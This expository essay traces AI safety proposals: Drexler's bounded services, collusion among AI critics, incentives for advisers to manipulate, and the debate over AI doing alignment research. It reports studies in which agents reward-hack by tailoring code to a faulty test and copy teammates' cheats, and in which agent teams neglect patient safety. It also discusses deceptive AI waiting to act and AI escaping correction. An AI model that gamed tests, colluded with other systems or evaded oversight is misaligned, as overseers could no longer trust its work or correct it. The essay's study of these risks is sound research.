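The safety argument begins with the fact that bounded tasks end. Bostrom had warned that agents with very different goals would all have reason to protect themselves and gather resources, because both help with almost any goal. Drexler replied that this applies to goals about the future, whereas a system that only has to translate one sentence gains nothing from still existing next year. He also expected optimisation to make services narrower. A translator optimised for quality and low cost has no computing power to spare for other plans, just as a racing car has no room for a busload of passengers.

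A task has to be limited in time and resources as well as in subject. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark that a machine trying to play the best possible game of chess could have reason to turn everything within reach into chess-playing hardware. Even with these limits, training might produce a system that pursues something other than the task its developers set. Wei Dai raised the same problem about oracles.

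A second premise is that services have separate roles. One service develops design software, another designs the robot, and a third operates the robot. Developers may not understand how a neural network works inside, but they can control what information it receives and whether it keeps any memory. Such control is harder for services that need broad knowledge, such as the translator.

The critics are useful only if they do not conspire with the systems they check. Drexler listed conditions that affect how likely this is.

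| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| Few systems take part | Many systems take part |
| Part of the group is enough | One defector can spoil the plan |
| The systems have similar histories and aims | They have different histories and opposed aims |
| They act repeatedly and see what the others do | They act once and see little of what the others do |
| They all know about these conditions | They know little about their situation |

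Developers can arrange most of the conditions on the right, and they have ordinary reasons to do so. Several rival proposals are better than one, and a single critic can expose a bad proposal. Drexler worried mainly about deliberate deception, but critics that are copies of one system can also miss the same flaw, just as copies of Hugh make the same mistakes.

The last premise is that people choose the goals. Drexler expected AI to take over fast tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile, because people are too slow. Strategic decisions usually leave more time, and he argued that a system that could make an excellent decision could also suggest several excellent options for people to choose from. They would still depend on the system that proposed the options. Drexler also argued that people can set objectives for AI research and watch for danger without taking part in every step, so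 their oversight need not slow it down.

### Oracles as advisers and as safety researchers

An oracle that gives advice is one more service in this model. Drexler saw that it would have a reason to manipulate its clients if its score depended on what happened after it spoke. Suppose plan A would be worth 100, but the client has only a 10% chance of accepting it. Plan B would be worth 60, with a 50% chance. If a rejected plan is worth nothing, A is worth 10 on average and B is worth 30. The adviser does better by recommending B, or by making A sound more attractive than it is. Drexler would score the advice instead by

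E[U | the client follows the advice],

where U is the value of the result. Plan A now scores 100 and plan B scores 60, however likely the client is to accept either, so the adviser gains nothing by being persuasive.

This is similar to counterfactual scoring, except that the clients, rather than a random process, decide which answers count. Some incentive to manipulate remains, because a medical adviser scored on real results could raise its score by frightening away the patients least likely to recover. Drexler also warned that competition between developers may favour the most appealing adviser, regardless of how it is scored.

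Drexler would ask many oracles how to build a safe successor, rather than just one as in Bostrom's bootstrapping plan, and would not have to trust any of them individually. Some would propose answers and others would criticize those answers. He saw no barrier to using very capable AI on the problem of controlling AI, provided developers kept the systems from colluding.

He even suggested a way to get a safe system out of unsafe ones. Suppose developers are about to build a very capable system whose aims they do not know. They could return to earlier saved versions, develop them in different ways, and have the resulting systems compete to write the shortest program that can learn a wide range of tasks, such as translation, robot control and theorem proving. A short enough program has no room for geography, history or a plan to take over the world. The developers would then train it on data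 of their choosing. They wouldn't need to understand the untrusted systems, but they would still have to get this training right, because the new program will acquire knowledge, and perhaps aims, from it.

### Would agents win anyway?

Drexler expected people to build general agents unless somebody prevented it, because services that can develop anything can develop agents too. He hoped that very capable security services would exist by then and could keep the agents under control. He also listed more ordinary dangers, including addictive applications and criminals with better tools.

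In a 2016 essay, the independent writer Gwern Branwen had given reasons to expect agents to replace tools like Karnofsky's map program. A tool has to wait for a person to read its output and act on it, so an agent that acts without the person will be faster and cheaper. Agents should also become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how to use their computing power.

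The services model addresses both points. Choosing an experiment can be a bounded task, and people can delegate the fast decisions while keeping the strategic ones. A service can even be an agent, as long as its task is bounded and other systems develop and upgrade it. Drexler did not show how much ability a system loses when its developers divide it into bounded services.

Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo, two AI safety researchers, assessed the report soon after it came out. Shah found it plausible that services would come first, but saw a case for integrated agents later, since neural networks trained as a whole often outperform systems assembled from separate parts. Ngo thought the ideas deserved attention but doubted many of the conclusions. Running a company, for example, is hard to divide into bounded services. One service can forecast sales and another can draft contracts, but much of a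 chief executive's work is the open-ended task of noticing how one thing affects another.

Drexler had expected different systems to provide different services, but by 2023 a single language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. That year he thought his general account still fitted, because people gave these broad models focused jobs through prompts and further training. But he conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had believed. The models also significantly weakened his argument that combining so many abilities in one system would be needlessly complicated. A model that can imitate many characters can also imitate a dangerous agent, whether or not it has goals of its own.

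Developers have since built the agents that Gwern predicted, and often organise them into teams. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, give the example of the large number of agents that together produced OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. So Gwern seems to have been right about what people would want, and Drexler was right that a very capable system need not be a single agent.

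### When bounded tasks add up

A company could use services with bounded tasks to pursue a goal that has no end. One service finds a profitable market, another writes the advertisements, and a third plans a campaign against regulation. When they finish, the company starts them again and goes on gaining money and influence.

Drexler's main reply to this worry was that a group of systems is structured differently from a single agent. A client can consult one service and then its competitor, and a group of rational agents need not behave as if it were maximising any one quantity. He accepted that the whole might still drift towards preserving itself and acquiring resources, since people keep useful services running and pay for more of them. He called these tendencies *tropisms*, a word for the way plants grow towards light, and compared them to the tendencies of an economy.

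The distinction is fair but not very comforting, since a fishing industry can empty a sea of fish without any fisherman wanting it to. Drexler agreed that services might together behave in ways that are risky and that nobody intended, and he wanted more research on how to avoid this.

### Groups of agents in practice

Three studies from late 2026 are relevant to these premises, but none tried the full arrangement Drexler recommended, in which differently trained critics keep no memory between tasks.

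In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass every test. The agents were instructed not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

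A good AI reviewer did not stop cheating from spreading. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat, nearly always marked "rejected", went on to cheat. The rejected code stayed in the record, where other agents could see how to pass the faulty test. Timing also mattered. After a warning from an honest teammate, only 20% of agents cheated when the record did not show whether the cheat had been accepted, compared with 82% when it was marked "accepted".

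Agents can copy a cheat without sharing a plan, so this was not collusion. The teams also had several features from the left side of Drexler's list. Most experiments used copies of a single OpenAI model, and the agents could see one another's work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so a more varied team might behave differently.

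Keeping tasks separate seemed to help. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems, so the results do not show how often cheating would start and spread in other work.

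Separate roles can cause a different problem, in which each agent leaves the safety of the whole system to the others. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. The agents had to choose between safety and cost, because treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Catching the necessary 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients would therefore cost at least $1,445 per patient.

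Teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, often made worse choices than that model did alone. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often and were less likely to notice harm or try to fix it. These differences accounted for 84% of the overall gap between teams and single agents. But the problem varies a great deal. When the task was to build a news recommender, the Mythos Preview team scored only 3 points below the single agent, and diffused responsibility explained less of the gap.

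Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and to add a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole program and free to change any part of it. The services model allows such a role, so Srinivasan and colleagues have not refuted it. But their results suggest that dividing up the work can remove a check that a single agent would have made anyway. Restoring that check took an agent with wider powers than the others, which partly undoes the separation of roles.

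In 77 scenarios, Paliskara and colleagues compared a single coordinator that served every user with teams in which each user had their own agent. The teams did worse in all four settings. In one setting, researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible result, while the coordinator achieved 64%. Larger teams also tended to stall. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

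Drexler argued against treating a group of rational agents as one agent, because they may fail to reach an outcome that would be better for all of them. But these teams show that a group too disorganised to act as one agent may also be too disorganised to serve its users well. Teams can become better organised, though. When a lead agent was told to put the most valuable jobs first, teams with four or eight users did better than the coordinator. In a test of booking urgent clinic appointments, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. The comparison is about usefulness more than safety, and the coordinator was an ordinary agent with more information, not the self-improving agent that Drexler wanted to avoid.

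### Bounded tasks in place of limited questions

Besides answering questions, Drexler's services can drive cars, carry out laboratory experiments and control robots. He thought confinement was unrealistic, because many developers would have powerful AI and there would always be more of it outside any one box than inside. Instead, he would limit what each service knows and have other services check its work. Episodes are still separate where developers use fixed copies with no memory, but many of today's agent teams keep shared files and long conversations. People still choose the goals and the important plans, though they no longer approve every action.

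In the services model, the limit on questions becomes a limit on each service's tasks. An oracle's designers could rule out a dangerous subject altogether by restricting questions, but the services together can work on any subject, including how to build the next generation of AI.

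## The case for letting AI systems do alignment research

If AI services can do any kind of research, as Drexler expected, they can also work on making the next AI systems safe. AI-assisted alignment means using AI for part or most of that work. Between 2015 and 2021, its supporters wanted AI to help people judge other AI, to advise alignment researchers, or to do the research itself, and they often did not distinguish between these three aims.

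### Helpers, advisers and researchers

Amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling, which researchers developed between about 2014 and 2018, use AI to help people judge other AI systems. The helper, such as a model that summarises a novel's plot for the judge, does not need any knowledge of alignment.

In March 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suggested practising this on existing models. GPT-3 had been trained on so much text about illness that it could probably give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it imitated them. Cotra's method, *sandwiching*, uses a model that is better at some task than one group of people and worse than another. For example, expert programmers train one copy of a coding model, and non-programmers try to train another copy to perform as well. The novices can use the model's explanations, split the problem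 up as in HCH, or hold debates, but they get no help from the experts. Researchers can then compare the two copies, which they couldn't do for a model that was better than everyone at the task.

Bostrom's 2005 bootstrapping plan already had people ask an oracle how to build a friendly successor, and Wei Dai's 2019 contest entry had an oracle predict the best new posts on alignment. Cotra expected her own proposal to produce good advice too, because models trained to be as helpful as possible could supply trustworthy forecasts and research assistance while the world was changing quickly. People would still choose which suggestions to try.

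Christiano made an early case for having AI do alignment research in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, on Arbital. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was studying how an agent could modify itself and still pursue the same goal. Christiano thought a human-level AI could probably solve this problem safely, so people should work on other problems. By September 2021, Richard Ngo was defending a much larger role for AI. He suggested to Yudkowsky that the decisive use of the first very capable AI could be to make progress on alignment faster than humans can.

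Success at one of these aims is weak evidence of success at the others. A critic that catches cheating on mathematics problems may be unable to invent a safer way to train a model, and a model that can invent such a method may be poor at evaluating it.

Christiano gave a broader reason for delegation when he spoke to Filan in December 2021. He expected only one to five years to pass between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour essentially obsolete. Machines would do an enormous amount of thinking in that time, and he believed things would go well only if some of them were working to protect human interests. A civilisation run largely by AI systems would then have to deal with many of the later dangers. A reader of *Bootstrapped Alignment*, a post from early 2021, recalled an earlier remark by Christiano that his own solution need only last "until all contemporary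 thinking about AI has been thoroughly obsoleted".

### Hubinger's four criteria

Any such plan needs a first system that is both safe and good enough to be worth using. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, judged each proposal by four criteria:

- **Outer alignment:** if a model really pursued what its training rewards, would people like the result?
- **Inner alignment:** will training produce a model that pursues this, and not something else that happened to score well?
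- **Training competitiveness:** could a team with a reasonable lead afford this training without losing the lead?
- **Performance competitiveness:** could the finished system do the jobs for which people want advanced AI?

The last two criteria are there because a system that does nothing would meet the first two. A system that nobody can afford to train, or that does nothing useful, does not reduce the danger from other systems. Hubinger counted helping with later alignment research as one way a system could reduce that danger.

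He did not score or rank the proposals, and most of his verdicts depend on something nobody knew. For the version of iterated amplification that imitates a person working with the current model, for example, outer alignment depends on whether HCH would be safe, and inner alignment depends on whether inspectors would catch deception as soon as it appeared. Training it would be competitive if imitating human language is an efficient way to learn. Its performance would fall short if hard problems need sudden insights that a tree of people cannot reproduce.

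Five of the 11 proposals were versions of amplification, and Hubinger treated recursive reward modelling as effectively another. Debate was also on the list. Two others, microscope AI and STEM AI, instead kept a very capable system under limits at least as strict as an oracle's.

### Microscope AI and STEM AI

With microscope AI, which Hubinger credits to the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, people learn from a model by examining its internals instead of asking it questions. Developers train the model to predict some body of data, such as medical records, and use transparency tools to check that it only predicts and does not search for ways to achieve a goal. They then use the same tools to study what it has learned. If it predicts a disease from a pattern that doctors had never noticed, the doctors can learn the pattern and decide what to do about it. The model never acts or writes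 messages that could manipulate its readers.

STEM AI answers questions only about science, engineering and mathematics. Its developers keep information about people out of its training and inspect the model to make sure it reasons only about these subjects. A system without a detailed model of human behaviour should be much worse at tricking humans. This approach is stricter than limiting an oracle's questions, since it restricts what the system reasons about as well as what people may ask.

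| Criterion | Microscope AI | STEM AI |
|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment | Doubtful, because a perfect predictor might contain deceptive optimisation | Doubtful, because the best possible problem-solver might come into conflict with people |
| Inner alignment | Depends on telling prediction from optimisation | Depends on keeping the system, and any models it creates, within the subject |
| Training competitiveness | Good for the predictor, unknown for extracting its knowledge | Depends on how hard science is to learn compared with language |
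| Performance competitiveness | Good for a few important decisions, poor for many small ones | Very good for technology, poor for almost everything else |

The check on microscope AI raises the old dispute about whether an oracle can lack goals. Someone could ask a good enough world model which action would best serve a given purpose, and Hubinger thought the model would have to do some optimising to answer. Developers would have to block such questions or find a safe way to answer them. If they can, microscope AI might suit alignment research quite well, because researchers make relatively few important decisions and have time to study before each one.

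STEM AI has the more basic problem that it is safe only as long as it does not think about people, while alignment research is about getting AI to do what people want. Hubinger concluded that it was the only one of the 11 proposals that could not do alignment work. It might even do harm by making advanced AI easier to build but no safer. He suggested using it to help indirectly, such as by emulating a human brain on a computer, but was unsure whether this would work.

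### Four premises

The case for handing over alignment research rests on four premises:

1. Alignment research is easier to check than to produce.
2. AI becomes useful for this research before it becomes too dangerous to use.
3. People can trust the early helpers enough to rely on their work.
4. What the helpers achieve also keeps the next generation safe.

The premises can partly substitute for one another. People hardly need to trust the helper if they can check every result, and they would need to check little if it were entirely trustworthy.

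### Is the research easier to check than to produce?

Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, wrote in *Alignment MVP* (2022) that he found it much easier to tell whether an idea for alignment was promising than to come up with a good one. He argued that a language model could produce 100 ideas, or a million, and people would only need to recognise the best. He added that if people could not recognise a good proposal even with AI assistance, they would also fail to adopt good proposals from humans.

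A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a discussion of Leike's essay, objected that choosing research because it looks promising to a human reviewer also favours research that only looks promising. Producing ideas in bulk makes this worse. Suppose one proposal in 10,000 is sound, and a reviewer approves every sound proposal but also one in 1,000 of the others. Out of a million proposals, the reviewer would approve 100 sound ones and about 1,000 unsound ones, so only one approved proposal in 11 would be sound. If one proposal in ten were sound, about 99% of those approved would be sound. Leike's comparison with human proposals is incomplete because human researchers produce far fewer ideas and have not been trained on the reviewer's verdicts.

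Sandwiching was meant to find ways of judging that work even when the judge knows less than the model. Wentworth thought it was the most promising part of Cotra's proposal, but gave an 80% chance that solving it in a way that carried over to other subjects would require a major conceptual advance.

AI could do some of the checking. In a written discussion in December 2022 with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture, Christiano described a single network with two outputs, one that proposes plans and one that judges them. Both learn from the same data. Alfour doubted that the judge would recognise a dangerous plan, because training could not include real examples of one. Christiano asked why the planner should be able to go beyond its training examples when the judge could not. The question is fair, but the two outputs might still use their shared knowledge differently. Christiano said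 his own research on eliciting latent knowledge was about that case.

Checking also limits how much time delegation can save. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* applies Amdahl's law, by which automating a share p of the work can speed up the whole by at most

1 / (1 − p).

Automating half the work can at most double its speed, and automating 90% can make it at most ten times as fast. The article considers whether an automated researcher could do 1,000 years of work in a week. That would be about 52,000 times the human speed, so people could do no more than 0.002% of the work themselves. If they spent even 1% of the original effort on checking, the research could go at most 100 times as fast.

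Wei Dai thought that alignment might depend on several questions for which there is no agreed way to check an answer. Readers can go through a mathematical proof line by line, but not a claim about what people ought to value or whether a machine is conscious, and philosophers may disagree about such claims for centuries. An AI system trained on human approval would learn to give answers that people find convincing. Wei Dai was more pessimistic than Christiano or MIRI about whether people would eventually reach good answers and how much support they would need.

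Christiano has replied that people who are safe and in control can leave such questions for later. This requires much less philosophy, but it assumes that living with AI will not distort people's thinking in the meantime. Christiano admitted to Filan that the possibility of such distortion scared him. If living with AI led people to different conclusions about what is good than they would have reached without it, he would not know which conclusions to trust. Once a whole society has settled on a mistaken view, nobody is left to point out the mistake.

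### Does useful ability come before dangerous ability?

Ngo thought there would be a period in which AI could do excellent research but could not, or would not, try to take over the world. Evolution had shaped human brains to survive and compete for power, and had hardly optimised them for science. Developers could instead train AI mainly for science and much less for survival and power. GPT-3 could already do some reasoning, but it lost track of what it was doing when it ran for long. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, written that same month, begins by observing that AI had met several "grand challenges", such as chess, with much less general ability than people had expected them to require.

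Yudkowsky answered that some abilities are too similar to separate. A system that learns to drive red cars can very nearly drive blue ones, even if it has never seen a blue car. He thought a system that learned to solve hard problems in one field would similarly be close to solving them in others, including the problem of how to get its way in the world.

The two agreed more about theorem proving. Yudkowsky thought a machine might become superhuman at formal proofs without becoming an agent, and said that if a proof alone could save the world, he would work on that at once. He considered science more dangerous because people have to understand and judge the results, the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world, and it has to plan experiments, which means searching for actions with particular effects. Alignment research also requires writing AI code and modelling human psychology in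 great detail. If anyone had to use a dangerously capable AI, Yudkowsky would rather they used it for engineering. This is close to STEM AI, which Hubinger criticized as unable to help with alignment.

Ngo suggested training a research system only on tasks that last a few hours or days, so that it never learned to pursue a plan for months. Yudkowsky pointed to Transformer-XL, a language model trained on passages of about 380 tokens that could then handle about 4,000. He would not have been surprised by another tenfold increase. Training a system only on short tasks may therefore not prevent it from pursuing much longer plans.

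Later events support Ngo on mathematics. By 2026 a large team of agents had produced OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations without attempting a takeover. But Yudkowsky had already accepted that mathematics might be a special case. The result is weaker evidence about a system that designs the training of its own successor and has to predict how people will respond.

Even if there is a safe period, it may be too short. In a MIRI chat in September 2021, Yudkowsky guessed that the first group to build a dangerously capable AI would have three months to two years before another group did the same, and that this was too little time to align a system powerful enough to stop the other group. He later wrote in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people cannot choose to solve only the safe, weak version of the problem, and that failure on the first really dangerous attempt would be fatal. Christiano's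 estimate of one to five years would leave more time for delegation, though he guessed that Yudkowsky would put the same interval at perhaps a month.

### Can people trust the first helpers?

Leike wanted a "minimal viable product", the simplest system that could speed up alignment research. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, since it could work faster and try many things at once. It also would not have to tell people everything it knew, as long as some of what it said was helpful.

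This standard allows a helper to withhold ideas but not to work against its users. A helper that withholds half its ideas is only less useful, while one that puts a hidden flaw into a training method could do more harm than having no helper. *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* makes the general objection that people who don't yet know how to align AI cannot trust a smarter AI to do good work on the problem. The essay puts the chance of human extinction at over 50% if companies carry out these plans the way they typically describe them.

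*Bootstrapped Alignment* offers one way round this. It claims that any method of aligning AI by optimising for approval or some other measure, including HCH and debate, will fail if the optimisation is strong enough. Such methods might still be good enough for a weak system, which could then help people design a strong one that is aligned by construction. The post favours this plan without much enthusiasm, mainly because building no AI seemed unrealistic and nobody knew how to build the strong system directly. One risk is that people might make the weak system too capable without noticing.

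Developers would at least have a chance to look for trouble early. Cotra thought small betrayals would probably come before large ones, while they could do little damage and researchers had time to study them. Christiano told Alfour that if deceptive AI turned out to be a real problem, researchers had a better than even chance of being able to study it in the laboratory first. Alfour expected an AI system to wait until it could succeed, in which case its earlier behaviour would reveal nothing. Christiano listed this among the ways his approach might fail.

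Hubinger suggested checking whether a model is *myopic*, which is easier to recognise than deception. A myopic model chooses each output by a fixed standard, such as how closely it matches what a person would say, and ignores the output's later effects. If inspectors could confirm that a model was myopic, they would rule out plans to behave well now for the sake of an opportunity later. They would still need tools good enough to tell whether a model was myopic, and a model that was already deceptive might try to hide from them.

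### Do the gains carry over?

A safe first helper achieves little if the third or fourth generation is unsafe. Christiano addressed this problem in his essay on self-improvement. He argued that if an AI shares human values and estimates things as well as people do, it can also estimate how good it would be to build a particular successor. It would not consistently overrate that value, so it would be as careful as its makers would want.

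Critics worried that even a tiny risk of error would add up over a long series of changes. Christiano replied that the series would be short. Ten improvements of 30% each make a system nearly 14 times as productive (1.3¹⁰ ≈ 13.8), and it can then redo the original work better. The older version could also monitor the new one, and a single small improvement would not put the new version far beyond the older one's understanding.

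Christiano also doubted that a serious flaw would stay hidden. To do so, it would have to change the program's goal while leaving its behaviour almost exactly as intended. That is unlikely to happen by accident when someone edits ordinary software, but it is much more likely in a neural network, because training selects the network only for its behaviour. The argument also assumes an AI that already shares human values, which is the hardest part to establish.

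In 2022, Alfour raised the related worry that an aligned system might build, or become part of, a larger system that is not aligned. Christiano thought this only moved the problem to a later step. A good overseer judges a plan partly by its effects on later alignment, so anyone who expects alignment to fail at a later step should be able to say which judgement goes wrong, and why. But each AI system could also be slightly worse than the last at judging its successor, without any single step looking like a mistake.

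People may not be able to reverse such a decline. Christiano gave Filan two reasons why it would be hard to take work back from AI: there might be no other way of doing the work nearly as efficiently, and by the time people saw that something was wrong, the machines might be able to stop them. He compared humanity's position to that of a very rich person whose instructions never lead to anything and who can't find out who is responsible.

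### From Leike's proposal to 2026

Leike's main worry was that a system able to speed up alignment research would be very similar to one that speeds up AI research in general. Day-to-day work in both fields consists largely of writing code and running experiments. He thought developers would automate AI research whatever he did, so the extra acceleration might be small. Even if he was right, safety work would have to keep up with AI that was improving faster.

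He suggested starting with code and with a language model trained on alignment research, which could discuss ideas with researchers. According to *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?*, OpenAI tried GPT-4 for alignment research and did not find it very useful.

In July 2023 OpenAI nevertheless adopted the idea, setting up a Superalignment team under Leike and the company's co-founder Ilya Sutskever and promising it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) summarises the plan, which was to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of roughly human ability and use it to solve the rest of the problem, all within four years. Leike and Sutskever left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team, so its end is better evidence about the company than about whether the plan could have worked.

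*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* describes similar plans at OpenAI and Anthropic, and says this approach is probably the closest thing to a plausible plan. *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* takes the approach's popularity as a bad sign. If companies rely on AI because they do not expect to solve alignment themselves, they are using an untried method on a problem of unknown difficulty. That is a good reason for caution, though it does not identify which premise is false.

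Anthropic estimated that in August 2026 its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models and did not separate alignment from other work, so it cannot settle whether safety research is keeping pace, which was Leike's concern.

### Which earlier ideas did the plans use?

The idea of using AI to help human judges can be traced most clearly from the earlier proposals to the later ones. Leike suggested that recursive reward modelling, which he had helped invent, might make his minimal system safe enough. The Superalignment team also planned to use AI to help evaluate other AI. Cotra drew directly on HCH, debate and iterated amplification. Christiano welcomed the idea of weak AI systems that improve alignment, but still saw many ways delegation could fail.

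The oracle plan had the same outline as Leike's, since both use a limited system to prepare for a more powerful one. But his essay does not mention the oracle plan, Drexler's services, microscope AI or STEM AI. Without evidence that he drew on these ideas, it is safer to say that they came first than that they led to his. Leike did observe that a research helper needs no access to the open internet or the real world. An oracle's designers would have imposed these limits for safety. Leike gave them as a reason the helper should be easier to align, but did not require them.
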